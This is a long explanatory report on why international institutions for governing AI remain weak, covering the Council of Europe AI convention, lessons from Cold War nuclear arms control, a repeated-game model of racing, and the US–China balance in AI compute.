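# Why international institutions for governing AI remain weak: power balance, diplomatic dialogue and learning from experience

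## What would strong international institutions for AI look like, and what exists today?

International governance of artificial intelligence is the effort of states to agree on rules for how governments and companies build and use AI. The field is young but already has many initiatives. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe inventory that attributes 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021 to international organisations and 154 to national authorities. Hardly any of these initiatives give an outside body the power to inspect a laboratory, settle a dispute or make a government change its policy. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman's review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes the international response as "overwhelmingly non-binding". Non-binding commitments are political promises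 that create no duties under international law.

An international institution is a lasting set of rules and bodies through which states regulate their conduct. Diplomatic immunity is one, though it has no headquarters. Another is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Institutionalization turns occasional cooperation into settled rules, procedures and bodies that survive changes of government and interest. For example, a summit starts to become an institution when it meets every year and has a secretariat that tracks what each state promised at the last meeting.

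Scholars have written, mostly in separate literatures, about three conditions that help this process. Balance means that power is distributed stably enough that no major state expects to gain more by racing ahead than by accepting mutual limits. Dialogue means regular official contact with known participants, an agenda and follow-up, so a single meeting between two presidents does not count. Learning means that governments change what they believe or do because of evidence, incidents or the record of earlier rules. No established theory joins the three, and they are most useful for sorting the evidence. They may also miss the main cause, for instance if the companies that build AI hold the decisive power.

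### A test of strength

Explaining why institutions are weak requires a way to tell weak ones from strong ones. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers one that political scientists and lawyers can both use. It grades international arrangements on three scales that can vary independently.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states. It is highest for an unconditional treaty duty and lowest for a document whose drafters expressly deny any intent to create law. Drafters can create intermediate levels of obligation with, for example, escape clauses, duties only to "endeavor" to do something, or duties that depend on national circumstances.

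Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires. It matters more between states than within them. A domestic court can take a vague standard such as "due care" and build precedent around it. There is usually no such court for international rules, so, as Abbott and colleagues point out, the actors who interpret a vague rule are mostly the ones it governs.

Delegation is the authority that states give third parties to settle disputes and to make and apply rules. For disputes, it ranges from political bargaining at the low end, through mediation and arbitration, to courts with binding judgments. For rules, it ranges from a forum for negotiations, through monitoring, to binding regulations with central enforcement.

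The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is binding and highly precise, and it delegates substantial authority. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is also binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, was moderately precise and expressly not binding.

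These scales don't measure whether states comply or how demanding the rules are. A treaty can score high even if states ignore it, or if its precise rules bind every member but require very little. Abbott and colleagues also don't claim that more legalization is always better, since a softer arrangement may suit states whose interests diverge. "Strong" therefore describes only an institution's structure. A practical assessment should also consider whether the institution has its own budget, whether it has its own staff, and whether it can survive a member's departure. An institution that collapses when one large state leaves still depends on the interests that created it.

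### How the existing institutions score

The table gives rough grades on these criteria to five AI institutions and, for contrast, to the IAEA. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The Council of Europe is a 46-state human rights organisation, separate from the European Union. The UN scientific panel is a group of experts who assess evidence about AI, and the UN Global Dialogue is a meeting where governments discuss AI policy.

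| Institution | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Budget and staff | If a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Low: a recommendation | Low: broad principles | Low: the OECD collects information on national policies | The OECD's own | The text stands for the others |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Low: a recommendation | Low to medium: much policy advice, few testable duties | Low: UNESCO offers tools and cannot penalise | UNESCO's own | The text stands; UNESCO adopted it while the United States was outside the agency |
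| Council of Europe convention (2024) | High on paper, with wide exemptions; not in force by late October 2026 | Low | Low: a conference of the parties, and national oversight | The Council of Europe's secretariat; parties from outside the organisation contribute | The other parties stay bound |
| UN scientific panel | None: it makes no rules | Does not apply | Low: it assesses evidence | UN support | Experts serve in a personal capacity, so no state holds a seat to give up |
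| UN Global Dialogue | None | Does not apply | Low: a forum | UN support | Meetings can go on, with less weight |
| IAEA (1957) | High: safeguards agreements are treaties | High: states account for nuclear material | High for an administrative body: inspectors verify, and the board can report a state to the UN Security Council | Its own, with a permanent inspectorate | The agency outlived North Korea's exit in 1994 |

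Even the IAEA only partly meets the last criterion. The agency survived North Korea's departure, but its inspectors have had no access to the country since 2009. If a state that left an AI institution were one of the few able to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, the institution's continued ability to constrain that state would matter more than its own survival.

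The OECD's recommendation shows what low precision does in practice. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, committed themselves to principles drawn from it, including fairness. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the EU fairness means banning facial recognition, while Chinese authorities permit systems that recognise ethnicity, in the name of social stability. (The EU's eventual law bans only some uses.) Both can claim to follow the principle. The problem with UNESCO's recommendation is a lack of enforcement. All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, but by 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency on the accompanying policy tools, and the rest faced no consequences.

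Non-binding texts do have some effect. The Council of Europe's negotiators deliberately took their legal definition of an AI system from the OECD to help governments converge on common terms. Abbott and colleagues describe this as a familiar path, in which non-binding declarations shape what states expect of each other and sometimes lead to more binding agreements. This path still depends on someone later writing the more binding agreement.

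Together, these bodies form what political scientists call a regime complex, several overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no agreed hierarchy. Tallberg and colleagues found no core global regulatory body for AI comparable to the World Trade Organization in trade. Roberts and colleagues call this a weak regime complex because the institutions have some links but mostly work separately.

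Membership is also very uneven. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, counted which states had joined seven leading initiatives. According to Chesterman, the body's principal researcher when it drafted the report, seven states, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, had joined all seven, while at least a hundred others had joined none. Few of the world's AI initiatives are treaties, so joining one usually means less than being party to a treaty. The count must also have left out the UNESCO recommendation, which too many states have adopted for a hundred to have joined nothing, so it describes only narrower initiatives. The broadest text on AI ethics is not binding, and the one binding treaty covers far fewer states. The IAEA combines wide membership with real powers, so an AI institution might too, but none does yet. At the UN's Summit of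 the Future in 2024, there was, in Chesterman's words, "no appetite and even less money" for anything architecturally ambitious.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the closest thing to binding international law specifically for AI. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

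The treaty is now open to the organisation's member states, the European Union, and the eleven non-European states that took part in the drafting: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. China and India are not among them. Like other states outside these groups, they can join only once the treaty is in force, and only by an invitation that every existing party has agreed to. The preamble refers both to a "globally applicable legal framework" and to extending cooperation to states "that share the same values", and the accession rules match the second phrase more closely than the first.

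The duties apply to governments. Each party must have measures to keep activities across an AI system's life cycle consistent with human rights, and measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine elections, courts and other democratic institutions. Where a system can significantly affect people's rights, those affected must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and they must have an authority to complain to. Governments should also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Governments must have a framework to identify and reduce risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate", and must assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

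Almost all of these duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, existing laws may be enough, the measures may include guidance with no legal force, and no provision is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations. So a government with decent laws on privacy and discrimination could plausibly ratify the treaty and change very little at home.

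The convention's separate rule for private firms matters most here because they build most frontier AI. A party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must announce its choice in a formal declaration, which it may later amend. The explanatory report adds that voluntary measures can suffice. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the clause as unclear, which makes the law less predictable in the sector where most development and deployment happens. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treaty's handling of public and private actors to the setting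 in which states negotiated it. The drafters reply that the duty itself is binding, whatever form the measures take, and that they expect the more hesitant states to move over time. That may happen, but the treaty sets no date for it.

In the declarations made so far, Norway and the EU said they would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, with the EU doing so through its 2024 AI Act. Ukraine instead chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify them.

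A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, even when a private contractor carries them out. Opinio Juris calls this a blanket exemption. Legally, that is a little overstated, because such activities must still comply with international human rights law, and the convention still covers ordinary policing and the civilian uses of dual-use systems. In practice the difference may be small, since each government decides for itself which activities qualify and no international inspector can check its decisions. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore not normally cover a frontier model still in training or early testing.

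Oversight is mostly domestic. Each party must set up or designate its own independent mechanism to monitor compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot impose a ruling. A party may leave at any time on roughly three months' notice, without giving a reason. By comparison, most arms control treaties let a state withdraw only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. This limit is also weak, because the state itself decides whether the condition is met, but the state must at least justify its withdrawal.

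These features give the AI convention high obligation, low precision and low delegation on the scales of Abbott and colleagues. They put the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and an earlier Council of Europe framework convention, on national minorities, in the same category. The ozone case is the encouraging one because states followed the vague Vienna Convention two years later with the Montreal Protocol, which has detailed and binding rules. The AI convention also allows for further instruments, but amending the convention itself is harder because every party must accept a change before it takes effect.

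None of the Framework Convention's duties apply to anyone yet. Signing shows an intention to join, but ratification is needed to create the duties. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026. Fifteen are Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Five are non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). The last is the European Union, which on 15 May 2026 became the first to ratify (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Dutch government's treaty database still listed only that ratification and no date of entry into force (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

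The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still missing must come from member states that have only signed the treaty or have not yet signed it. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2024 that states are historically slow to ratify Council of Europe conventions, which is a problem for a technology that changes this fast. After the fifth ratification, the convention would take at least three more months to enter into force. If that ratification arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

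## How can balance, dialogue and learning produce institutions, and did they do so for nuclear weapons?

The ozone treaties grew from a vague convention into binding limits, but they required governments to give up refrigerants and spray-can gases, which mattered little to national security. Nuclear weapons are a harder test because the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and each expected the other to cheat. Between 1957 and 1991 they still built up treaties, inspection rights and standing commissions. Different scholars credit the distribution of power, the information the rivals exchanged, or what their leaders came to believe about nuclear war. Which explanation is right matters because two governments can open talks within weeks but cannot create a balance of power just by deciding to.

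### Power, information and ideas

Realism is a school of international relations that starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Because nobody will rescue a state that falls behind, realists expect governments to ask who gains more from a deal, as well as whether they gain at all. Joseph Grieco made this case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), against scholars who had treated cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. Even a treaty that everyone honours can strengthen a rival. If two states are about equal and neither expects to pull ahead, equal limits preserve the balance between them. If one is ahead, equal limits cause it to lose its lead, while the other side sees limits that preserve the lead as a way to keep it behind.

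Scholars dispute how often this fear blocks agreement. Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* uses a formal model to show that it impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a later exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. The dispute matters less for a technology with two leading states, because both sides expect cooperation to be difficult in that case.

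Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is the best-known work on the more optimistic side. Keohane accepted that nobody can enforce agreements between states, and argued that states often miss deals they would both like because they know too little about each other's conduct and intentions. Institutions can help by providing regular meetings, common reporting and a record of who complied. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, summarises this school's reasoning with the example of spy satellites. The implicit threat of losing its own satellites can keep each side from shooting down the other's. The threat works only if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other and can see what the other does.

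Both accounts take what governments want as given. The political scientist Joseph Nye asked how governments' wants and beliefs change. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) found that no overall set of rules governed the superpowers' security relationship, but that rules on particular subjects constrained them somewhat. He traced different degrees of learning in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, how to control them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of deterrent forces. Learning helped produce rules, which in turn shaped what officials learned.

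A government doesn't learn the way a person does, because its officials can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts about the bomb. According to Nye's notes, in 1965 a Soviet general, Talenskii, called it a dangerous illusion that thermonuclear war could still serve political ends, while a lieutenant colonel, Rybkin, warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament". Learning doesn't always favour restraint, either. After watching the Soviet Union keep missiles on trains in garrison, the US Air Force decided that doing the same might be safe enough.

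Arms control also needed ideas, which Emanuel Adler credited to an "epistemic community", a network of experts with a recognised claim to knowledge, shared beliefs about cause and effect, and a common policy aim. He argues in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) that American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control at home, the US government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not check their theories against experience. This gave abstract models and their makers unusual influence.

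### A race between two states, in numbers

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how the three mechanisms interact. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. In every round, two states each choose to restrain themselves or to race. Each gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they play only once, each state does better by racing whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

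Now let the game repeat without end, and let each state threaten permanent retaliation: it restrains itself until the other races, and then races forever. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. A state that keeps its word gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping faith is at least as good when

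*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Two selfish states can maintain restraint if each values the next round at least half as much as the current one. This threshold varies with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | What changes in the game | Lowest *d* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, cheating seen at once | Nothing | 0.50 |
| One state expects to do well in an open race | Mutual racing pays it 2.5 | 0.80 |
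| A state values its lead as much as its own payoff | Racing alone pays it 10 | 0.78 |
| Cheating goes unseen for three rounds | The cheat collects 5 three times | 0.79 |
| Each round of cheating has a one-in-three chance of discovery | The cheat collects 5 for three rounds on average | 0.75 |
| An accident shows that mutual racing is a disaster | Mutual racing pays −5 | 0.20, if the threat to race is credible |

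The second row shows the realists' point about balance. A leader that expects 2.5 from an open race loses little when the agreement breaks down, so it needs patience of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8 to stay in. The weaker state's patience doesn't help, since either state can end the deal. The third row adds Grieco's concern. If a state counts every unit of lead over its rival as an extra unit of gain, racing alone is worth 5 + 5 = 10, and the threshold is 7/9.

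Dialogue and inspection work by shortening the time that cheating stays hidden. If it stays hidden for three rounds, the cheat's average payoff is 5(1 − *d*³) + *d*³, which falls to 3 only when *d*³ reaches 0.5, or *d* about 0.79. To describe poor monitoring, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) replaces this fixed delay with a fixed chance *q* that each act of cheating sets off an alarm. With the payoffs used here, Dasdan's condition for permanent restraint becomes *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*), so *d* must be at least 0.75 if the chance is one in three and about 0.91 if it is one in ten. Dasdan also proved that no other arrangement based on public signals can do better at securing permanent restraint, as long as a cheat can always get at least the payoff from mutual racing.

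An accident can teach leaders to expect worse from a race. If they come to believe that mutual racing has a payoff of −5, the formula gives a threshold of (5 − 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.2, and even rather short-sighted governments should hold back. But this threshold is right only if restraining alone has also become worse than −5, perhaps because the rival's recklessness harms everyone and the restrained state is also left weaker. If restraining alone still has a payoff of 0, a state whose rival is racing would rather hold back than race, so its threat to race forever is not believable. The game has become Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. The harshest believable punishment is then a settlement in which the cheat has to restrain itself while the other side races. That holds the cheat to 0 and puts the threshold at (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. A frightening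 accident helps in either case, but in the second it helps less than the simple formula suggests.

An accident could also convince leaders that the payoff from racing alone is less than 3. Each side would then hold back without being threatened, as long as it was confident that the other would too. Dasdan notes that researchers disagree on whether the AI race already has this structure. Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

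The game's largest omission may be bargaining. Fearon points out that there are almost always many ways to write a treaty, and states must settle on one before anybody can enforce it. A long future (high *d*) makes cheating less attractive, which can help an agreement survive. But it also makes the terms more valuable, because each side will live with them for longer, so both have reason to hold out for better ones, which can delay an agreement by years.

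The game's payoffs also stay fixed from round to round, whereas weapons accumulate, so a state that races today may be stronger tomorrow. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models arms as a way for states to get what they want in other disputes even if nobody attacks. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens combine military build-ups with diplomacy in a repeated game and find cycles of peace, arms races and conflict instead of lasting disarmament. The simple game also leaves out legislatures, armed services, companies and false alarms. Under permanent retaliation, a single false alarm would end cooperation for good. Nor can the game explain learning, because the modeler has to write any lesson into the payoffs.

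### From the missile crisis to the ABM Treaty

The first serious attempt at nuclear control failed while only the United States had nuclear weapons. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure at length. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe list more causes, including Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. In the terms of the game, the leader offered a deal that the other side, at least, saw as preserving the leader's advantage.

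Sixteen years later the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. For thirteen days in October 1962 the two governments bargained by letters, some of which took many hours to transmit and translate. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ended the crisis with a message that Radio Moscow broadcast to save time. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between the capitals. In August they and Britain signed the partial test ban treaty.

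The crisis gave leaders a reason to take up ideas that already existed. Thomas Schelling, an economist in the expert community that Adler describes, had proposed a direct link before the crisis, and experts from both blocs had met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to detect nuclear tests. Taking up these ideas after a near miss was still learning, and it fits Adler's account well, since a frightened government can act quickly only on proposals that someone has prepared. *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis (Weil, 2011), compares learning with other possible explanations of Khrushchev's behaviour, including the nuclear balance, the Soviet quarrel with China and domestic politics, all of which were changing in the same years.

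The limits of the test ban had more to do with information. Negotiators wanted to ban all tests, but underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the governments could not agree on how many inspections each would allow on its territory. The Soviet Union offered two or three a year, and the United States asked for seven. They therefore left out underground tests, which continued for decades, and banned those that each side could detect from outside the other's borders. Neither side needed inspectors to check compliance with this narrower ban, so a treaty that delegated almost no authority was possible.

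The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was a different bargain, which let five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and required all other parties to do without them and accept inspection by the IAEA. The superpowers shared an interest in keeping the group small, and they could offer the other states help with civilian nuclear energy. The United States had tried this exchange since the 1950s under its Atoms for Peace programme. Nye explained in a 1987 interview, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, that the programme exported peaceful technology partly to gain leverage over how other countries used it.

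Limits on the superpowers' own forces came last. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969 and led to two agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. If one state can shoot down incoming missiles, the other can no longer count on being able to retaliate, so it builds more missiles to get through. Leaving both populations exposed removes that incentive.

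American officials put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967. He rejected it on the grounds that defences kill nobody. Five years later his government signed a treaty based on it. Adler treats this as the central case, in which a theory developed by one country's experts became a rule for both. A realist would say that Soviet leaders may have accepted the limit because they expected to lose a race to build missile defences, whatever they thought of the theory. The US Senate had approved an American system in 1969 by the narrowest possible margin, and Soviet leaders could reasonably fear that it would outperform their own.

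The two accounts are compatible, and the treaty's supporters may not have agreed on a single account themselves. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) separates three aims people have for such agreements, which are to reduce weapons, to make the balance more stable, and to gain an advantage. The ABM Treaty's creators and supporters advanced all three at once. Adler likewise found that the American experts were a coalition of factions with common ground against their rivals. People can support such a treaty for different reasons, so it doesn't require a common understanding of the danger.

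### Did parity come before agreement?

Most historians date rough parity in strategic nuclear forces to around 1970. If balance is a precondition for agreements, they should have come after that, but the record is mixed.

| Agreement | Strategic balance | How the parties check it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (1957) | Clear American lead | Inspectors | Still operates |
| Hotline (1963) | Clear American lead | Nothing to check | Both sides modernised it several times |
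| Partial test ban (1963) | Clear American lead | Each side's own sensors | Still in force |
| NPT (1968) | American lead, shrinking | IAEA inspection of states without the bomb | Still in force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Rough parity | Satellites and a standing commission | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Rough parity | On-site inspection | The United States left in 2019 |
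| New START (2010) | Rough parity | Inspections and data exchange | Russia suspended it in 2023; its term ended in 2026 |

Not every institution required parity, since the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union at the time of the test ban. But the kind of agreement that states could reach changed around 1970. Earlier agreements required little sacrifice from the superpowers or mainly restricted other countries. Agreements that capped or cut the superpowers' own strategic forces came only when neither was far ahead. The Soviet leadership wanted recognition of its new position as well as security. Leonid Brezhnev, who succeeded Khrushchev, demanded "coequal security" with the United States, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*.

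Even then, parity was only approximate. The 1972 freeze allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States 1,054, but the Americans kept more bombers and warheads, and the negotiators accepted inequalities that roughly offset each other. Balance made an agreement possible but did not make it effective, because the agreement left out missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and warhead numbers rose steeply on both sides in the following decade.

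Mutual vulnerability may be a better measure of balance than equal numbers of warheads. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. In 1968 the United States still had more warheads than the Soviet Union, but it could not expect to fight a nuclear war and escape retaliation, and another thousand warheads would not have changed that. Mutual vulnerability fits the timing of the treaty better, but it is harder to test because governments disagreed at the time about how vulnerable they were.

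The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is hard to explain if fear of relative loss decides everything. It eliminated the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles, as CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to believe that security between the two could only be "mutual", and from 1985 to 1987 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the Americans to do the same. He also accepted American scientists and seismic equipment near Soviet test sites, which Khrushchev's negotiators would hardly have considered. This looks like a change in beliefs about what security requires, but the Soviet economy could also no longer sustain the arms race, and a single case cannot separate the two causes.

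The last column of the table is more troubling for the theory. Most agreements from before parity have lasted, while most of those that depended on it have ended. This is most likely because precise limits on the strongest states hurt them more, so they have more reason to leave when conditions change. A limit negotiated between two rivals may stop making sense when one declines or a third emerges. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it worried less about Russia than about missiles from smaller states. It left the intermediate-range treaty after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile, but by then it was also concerned about China, which the treaty had never bound.

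Regular contact did not save New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) traces its decline. The two governments paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and their joint commission held no session after October 2021. The United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both said they would still respect the numerical limits, but neither could now check the other's compliance. The dialogue had been well designed, with a standing commission that met regularly and could call special sessions, but it broke down over a war outside its agenda. Ties between experts did not guarantee lasting cooperation either. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* credits networks of scientists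 and strategists with supporting several US–Russian nuclear programmes in the 1990s, many of which later faltered.

An agreement without inspections can fail from the start. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in violation of it until defectors exposed the programme. Wasil and colleagues contrast this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit industrial sites and oversee the destruction of stockpiles. Inspectors can also miss secret work. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly revealed Iran's secret nuclear work, and the agency then inspected and found violations.

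This evidence concerns one weapon and mostly two governments. Power, contact and beliefs tended to change together, so the evidence cannot show how much each contributed. It does suggest that shocks and ideas prepared in advance can produce useful institutions between unequal rivals. Serious limits on the rivals themselves have required that neither expected to win and that both accepted a way to verify compliance, and the limits have lasted only as long as those conditions did.

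### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Many proposals for AI borrow from nuclear institutions, most often the IAEA. Hatz sorts the 43 works into those on the early years of a transformative technology, on security strategy, on international institutions and agreements, and on domestic safety rules. Most of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of tracking software, the speed of AI development and the prominence of private actors. Several add that no event has given governments a shared sense of danger about AI, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

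Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison because it gives researchers a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, warnings from plans that failed, and a reason to consider ambitious proposals, since serious people once made similar ones. None of these uses requires AI to resemble a nuclear weapon. The defence is fair but easy to satisfy, because almost any history can supply a warning. The review was also unlikely to find the analogy useless, as it included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history and engaged closely with a nuclear case.

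*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the critics' case more bluntly, citing three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial and non-weapons uses. Second, AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. A few firms dominate the production of advanced chips, but smugglers move chips across borders, competitors catch up, and developers find ways to do more with less computing power. Third, AI's strategic value rises by degrees, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. The article recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as better models.

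These are strong objections to copying the NPT, which works by keeping a technology from most of the world, but weaker ones to copying SALT. Both superpowers already had the weapons, so limiting their missiles required a way to count them. An agreement between two states that both build frontier AI would likewise depend on whether each can check what the other is doing. How easily others can acquire the technology matters mainly because a third state or a company might undermine the agreement.

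Commercial use does not rule out inspection either. The chemical industry is large and private, and many of its substances have both civilian and military uses, yet 193 states accept international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the biological weapons treaty because it might expose companies' proprietary information. AI companies guard their models and methods at least as closely, so inspecting them could well meet the same objection.

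The hardest technical question in this debate is whether anyone could verify limits on AI. Among the works in Hatz's review, Baker argues that this could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but note that, unlike nuclear materials, chips emit no detectable radiation and trained models can be copied and released. Hickey concludes from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that verification becomes easier if engineers can make permitted and forbidden systems distinguishable. Ding argues from past nuclear safety cooperation that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical contact and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. If so, some help with AI safety would be more a result of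 good relations than a way to create them.

Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and judges AI less favourable for coordination on most of them. AI development has both military and economic motives, so an agreement that settled the military rivalry would leave the commercial one in place. AI also brings prestige, whereas chemical weapons are taboo. The grades are Dasdan's own judgement, and some rest on strong claims, such as that civilian and military AI are inseparable. The point about two motives is harder to dismiss, because Cold War missiles had no comparable commercial market.

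Balance may also work differently for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. In Stafford and colleagues' model of a technology race, also included in Hatz's review, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous because a small advantage in speed can decide who wins. Nuclear parity became tolerable because a state that could retaliate after any attack gained little from more warheads. If AI's value rises by degrees, as AI Frontiers maintains, there is no level beyond which more capability adds little, and the leader always loses something by accepting a ceiling. The negotiators of 1972 could at least count launchers, but Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would mean.

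## Is there a stable balance of power in AI?

If two governments tried to limit AI the way the SALT talks limited missiles, their negotiators would probably begin by counting chips, which are physical objects that only a few firms can make. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Yet the best Chinese models have at times come close to the best American ones. Whether the two countries are near a balance therefore depends on what one measures, and every measure leaves out something important.

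### Compute, chips, money and models

National shares show where chips are, which can differ from who uses them. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia gains capability without adding to China's share. Smuggling makes the shares more uncertain. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is a 2022 chip from the American company Nvidia that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI's estimates exclude computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

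Totals also don't show how much computing power a country can concentrate in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a site of this size may be enough for China to keep competing.

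The gap in chip production is wider still. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million far more powerful ones. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. This comparison uses rated processing power and leaves out memory, software and the links between chips. Huawei connects 384 chips in a single system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but its less mature software probably wastes more of the rated power. Nvidia's output also depends on Taiwan. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so a blockade of Taiwan would cut off the American supply too.

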